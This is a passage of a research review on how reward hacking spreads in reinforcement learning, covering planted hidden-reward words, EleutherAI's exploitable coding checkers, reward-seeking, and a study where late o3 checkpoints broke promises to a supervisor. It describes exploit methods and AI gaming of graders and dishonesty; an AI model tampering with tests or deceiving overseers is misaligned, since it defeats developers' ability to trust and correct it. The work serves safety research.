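Each hacked response gets a smaller advantage as the hack spreads, but the total advantage of hacked responses grows until half the responses in the group contain the hack. The hack's spread therefore accelerates at first, then slows as fewer honest responses remain for comparison.

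Before that, the model has to produce the hack during training. A behaviour that occurs in 0.16% of responses appears in about 2.5% of groups of 16 responses, and in roughly one in five batches of 128.

The clip also affects how quickly a hack can spread. At the common setting of ε = 0.2, a one-word hack would need about 32 rounds of updates to rise from 0.16% to 50%. At DeepSeek's setting of ε = 10, it could do so in three.

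Correct solutions can slow the spread of a hack. If four other responses in the group solve the question and earn the same reward, a single hacked response gets an advantage of +1.48, compared with +3.87 if it alone earns the reward. If all the others solve the question, the hacked response's advantage is zero. A hack that replaces the solution, such as tampering with tests, therefore spreads mainly on questions the model can't solve.

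A hack that earns a bonus on top of the normal reward can also spread on easy questions. When all 16 answers to a question are correct, even a tiny bonus has its full effect on the advantages, as a format point does.

### A hack planted on purpose

In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing for model training, published experiments with a hack it had planted. It trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, for 100 steps with 128 responses per step. A typical task was to write a short text on the benefits of exercise that followed nine rules, such as writing exactly five sentences, using no commas and including the word "energy" at least twice.

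A program checked the rules and gave a visible score. It also gave a hidden reward of 1 if the response contained a chosen word, usually "silver", which had nothing to do with the task. The total was

$$r = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{visible}} + w\, r_{\text{hidden}}$$

where *w* is the weight of the hidden reward. The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. Because the word is either present or absent, nobody has to judge whether a response contains the hack.

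To test the effect of starting frequency, Prime Intellect had the model write a story about an ancient forest, a simpler prompt with no rules to follow. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training (%) | Steps until half the responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31 | 45 |
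| Tuesday | 0.16 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Above 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency saved about three to five steps. Below 1%, the pattern was less regular. "Ocean" took 26 steps longer than "midnight", but "copper" took only one step longer than "ocean".

Small counts may explain this. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so the company probably counted the words in 640 responses. "Tuesday" would then have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The table is good evidence that rare words take longer to spread than common ones, but we can't use it to estimate precisely how long a rare word will take.

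Prime Intellect's runs are too small to support its conclusion that no behaviour is too rare for training to amplify. Each run generated 12,800 responses, so a behaviour with a frequency of one in a million would have had about a 1.3% chance of appearing at all. In a run of R1-Zero's size, with about 5.3 million responses, it would appear about five times. A hack must therefore be rarer to be safely ignored in a larger run.

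### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Prime Intellect then returned to the prompts with rules and the word "silver", and changed how the program calculated the visible score.

| Visible score | Course during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the response passes every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
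| 1 if the response passes any rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible task was nearly impossible and slowest when the model could gradually improve at it. The company's explanation is that the visible task and the hidden reward compete to influence training, since each response provides very little information. When all the responses get similar visible scores, only the hidden reward distinguishes them.

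The advantage formula gives a concrete version of this argument. Take a group of 16 with a hidden weight of 0.1 and one response that contains "silver". If all the visible scores are equal, that response gets an advantage 4.1 higher than the others. If half the visible scores are 0.6 and half are 1.0, the word is worth only about 0.55. A response that contains "silver" but has the lower visible score then gets −0.49, so GRPO makes it less likely. (Prime Intellect describes the advantage only as a comparison with the group's average. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the competition would be weaker.)

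The figures fit this account only loosely. The two averaged scores changed in similar ways, yet the hack took 19 steps longer in one run than in the other. That gap is larger than the 7 to 11 steps separating the run that averaged all the rules from the two runs with a perfect visible score. Prime Intellect reports no repeat runs, so chance could explain some of these differences. The result for the nearly impossible task is clearer. Moderate difficulty only delayed the hack, since "silver" reached half the responses in all five runs.

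The planted word earns a bonus, so a model can gain from using it even on the two easy tasks that it already solves. A model that passes every test honestly gains nothing by tampering with the tests. The danger of easy tasks therefore doesn't extend to test tampering, while the danger of very hard tasks applies to both kinds of hack.

Blocking a known hack can backfire for the same reason. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", and the hack became stronger. The model could rarely satisfy the rule anyway, because so many ordinary words contain a "v". Its visible score stopped improving, and the hidden reward was the only one it could still raise. Before adding a check against a hack, developers should confirm that the model can pass it by doing the task as intended.

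### Warnings in the prompt

Another experiment added a system message, an instruction placed before the task. One version prohibited the model from writing about metals or metallic colours, and another allowed it to optimise for any scoring patterns. The table gives the step from which "silver" consistently appeared in more than half the responses, for the 1-billion-parameter model and a related 3-billion-parameter model.

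| System message | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Don't write about metals | 41 | 53 |
| Any scoring pattern is allowed | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

The warning sped up the hack in both models. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words such as "silver" more likely, and that small models handle the "do not" poorly. If so, the warning speeds up the hack by making the models use these words more often from the start. Counting how often the models write "silver" under each message before training would test this directly.

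The message banned a topic without mentioning hacking, and the model didn't know that a word from that topic earned reward. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect the same effect from an instruction such as "do not modify the tests", particularly in a larger model. The company nonetheless summarises the result as a warning against telling a model not to hack.

### The moment of take-off

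The word "silver" appeared in almost no responses at first, then rose to about half of them over roughly 20 steps. In every run where the hack took hold, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of when the share of responses containing the word rose above 50% and stayed there.

This timing follows from the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1, which is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of responses that earn it. The variance is largest when *p* is 50%, so by the time it peaks, half the responses already contain the hack and the peak is too late to serve as a warning. The rise before the peak is more useful, because the variance reaches about a fifth of its maximum when only 5% of responses contain the hack. But a developer can plot this curve only for a hack that someone already suspects, because the variance from an unknown hack is mixed with that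 of the normal reward.

Other changes in the text may reveal an unknown hack. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday" in the forest stories, the frequency of nine other tracked words changed by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest story. A hack that fits into normal responses would cause fewer such changes.

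Each run cost less than a dollar and took about half an hour, so these experiments are easy to repeat. But they differ greatly from real training runs because they use tiny models and reward the hack directly, whereas a model in ordinary training has to find a flaw in the checker by chance. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that small runs are informative, since the same post offers free credits for its training service.

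### Exploits that the model has to find

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a more realistic environment called djinn. It has about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. In the easiest kind, the program only needs to contain a certain string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the program can replace the test inputs with ones whose answers it already contains. The problem descriptions contain hints about the flaw, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages.

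A secure checker also scores every program. The difference between the two checkers' scores is an estimate of the hacking rate, although it also includes honest programs with mistakes that the faulty checker misses.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many settings, including second attempts with feedback and different mixtures of exploits. The gap between the two checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from honest mistakes, so the models learned to hack even more slowly than that.

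A separate experiment shows that a model's ability to hack doesn't predict how often it will. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's lower tendency to use exploits unprompted also explains its slow learning in the reinforcement-learning runs.

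The design of the environment may also have slowed the hacking. The planted word "silver" earned reward on every prompt, but the 26 exploits were spread over 750 problems. Each one works on only about 29 problems on average, so a trick the model discovers on one problem fails on most of the others, and training often penalizes it. A real run whose checker has a single flaw affecting every problem would be closer to the "silver" case.

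Asking Qwen to look for exploits sped up hacking in djinn, whereas permission to optimise for scoring patterns stopped the larger Llama model from hacking within 100 steps. These results need not conflict, because a request to search makes a programming model try exploits more often but can't make a model guess that a story should contain "silver".

### What the starting model contributes

*Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning, finds that training can lead a model to use different strategies on different types of problem, choosing among those it encountered in pretraining. Selecting a strategy sometimes contributes more to the gain than improving one. Training could likewise strengthen a hack on only some problems. A model might rarely guess without reasoning overall but do so often on one type of problem where guesses earn reward, and training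 would then make guessing more common on that type. Developers should therefore count how often a suspected hack occurs on each type of problem.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasises the state of the model before reinforcement learning. One of its main ideas is a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which behaviours that start out common become more common. The first rows of the table on rare behaviours show the same effect. This effect suggests that a few hundred fine-tuning examples could matter a great deal if they contain a hack, because they would move the hack past the slow initial phase of its growth.

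Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework intended to quantify which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several training pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures that produce misaligned traits so that developers can remove those pressures instead of treating the symptoms.

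Developers can calculate a much simpler measure from saved responses. It is the covariance between a behaviour and the advantage:

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar{A}_{\text{with}} - \bar{A}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Here *p* is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and the two averages are the mean advantages of responses with and without it. A positive value means that the batch favours the behaviour. For example, if 2% of responses guess without reasoning, with a mean advantage of +0.80, and the rest average −0.02, the covariance is about +0.016, so the batch favours guessing even though it is still rare. The covariance can't show why the batch favours a behaviour, and it is also positive for a harmless phrase that tends to appear in correct answers.

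The experiments broadly support the idea that a behavior spreads sooner if the model already shows it before training. A planted word spread sooner if the model already used it, and Qwen models, which seldom used exploits unasked, were slow to learn them. The evidence on task difficulty and competing rewards comes mainly from Prime Intellect's small runs, though the arithmetic of GRPO supports it. EleutherAI's models were fairly good at programming and could earn reward without hacking, which may also explain why hacking grew so slowly, but EleutherAI didn't vary task difficulty to test this.

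Counting hacks in a model's responses before training can identify likely hacks but can't rule out rare ones. If a developer reads 3,000 responses and finds no example of a hack, its frequency is probably below 0.1%. At just under that frequency, the hack could still appear about 5,000 times in a run the size of R1-Zero's, even if training never made it more common. The count also includes only hacks that somebody thought to look for.

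### Hacking and pursuing reward

The hacks so far have been particular behaviours, such as writing a word or changing a test. A model could instead learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses several examples to distinguish this from reward hacking. A boat in a well-known video-game experiment hacked its reward by driving in circles, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a language model might consider faking its way past the tests but write proper code because it decides that a grader would notice. That model is reward-seeking, although it has not hacked the reward.

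The model that shrank its responses to nine tokens, described in the section on format rewards, hacked its reward in the same way as the boat. Those responses show no sign that it thought about a grader. Reward hacking in an open reproduction is therefore not evidence that the model pursues reward itself.

A general strategy, such as reasoning about the grader, can earn reward on more kinds of task than a specific trick can. Suppose a run has 1,000 kinds of task with 1,000 responses to each. A trick that appears in 1% of responses but works on only one kind of task earns reward about 10 times. Reasoning about the grader would earn reward about 100 times if it appeared in 0.01% of responses and worked on every kind. *Physics of RL* studies this trade-off with a toy model, in which adding more varied tasks can make reward-seeking dominate after training even if it starts with a lower probability.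 The post presents this result as a hypothesis about real models.

Others doubt that today's models pursue reward itself. One reader, commenting on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 probably wouldn't seize control of its reward if it could. The reader thinks o3's goal is to complete the task, and that it has this goal only in certain programming contexts. The reader still expects that more training of this kind could make capable models at least partly reward-seeking.

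### The test on o3

A model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader as long as the developers and grader agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested cases where they disagree. The team fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and the users or developers prefer the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The team didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want.

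The measure, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define it, is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *f* is a feature such as a particular way of writing loops, *G* is the grader and *D* is the other authority. The first rate comes from the copy that learned that the grader wants *f*, and the second from the copy that learned the reverse. If a model uses the feature 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 points. Because both sets of documents discuss the same features, a change that comes only from reading about a feature should largely cancel out.

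The team applied this to saved checkpoints from an o3 training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, though how strongly varied by evaluation. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to preferences in general.

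A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could then finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
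| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it learned anything from the documents. The documents had their largest effect when they said that the grader rewards honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the documents drawing attention to honesty in general.

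The team checked the method on models with known habits. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less fully. The team also trained three models, each to flatter one particular authority. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured that authority.

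These results are good evidence that training made o3's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues state that their definition also covers a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and OpenAI hasn't published them, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

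### The attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, so outsiders can run a similar test. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on these checkpoints during an AI safety training course and did not find the effect. vigji published the result on 4 December, along with the code, the documents and every evaluation output.

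Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote two days later that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result is a counterexample, at least on this measure, but several differences between the models could explain it.

OpenAI's training run was probably much larger and more varied than Olmo's, and the toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that variety matters. The early o3 checkpoint had a gap of only 16 points on the honesty test, so a small replication might miss the effect in a model at a similarly early stage.

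Olmo's earlier training also differs from that of the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo's developers fine-tuned it on examples and then on preferences between responses, which may have given it habits that reinforcement learning didn't overturn. Olmo may also have a weaker concept of a grader, in which case documents about the grader's preferences would have little effect on it.

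Reinforcement learning did change how Olmo responds to tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with version 3.1, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The later model's output mentioned that it might be under evaluation about twice as often. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader.

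Olmo's training may have given it too few chances to hack. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in programming environments deliberately made hackable. It learned to hack, and some runs also produced misaligned behaviour on other tests. Measuring the grader gap before and after that training would help distinguish between the explanations. If the gap grew, as it did in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, hackable tasks would be a more likely cause of reward-seeking than reinforcement learning in general. If it stayed near zero, Olmo's size or its weak idea of a grader would be the better explanation.
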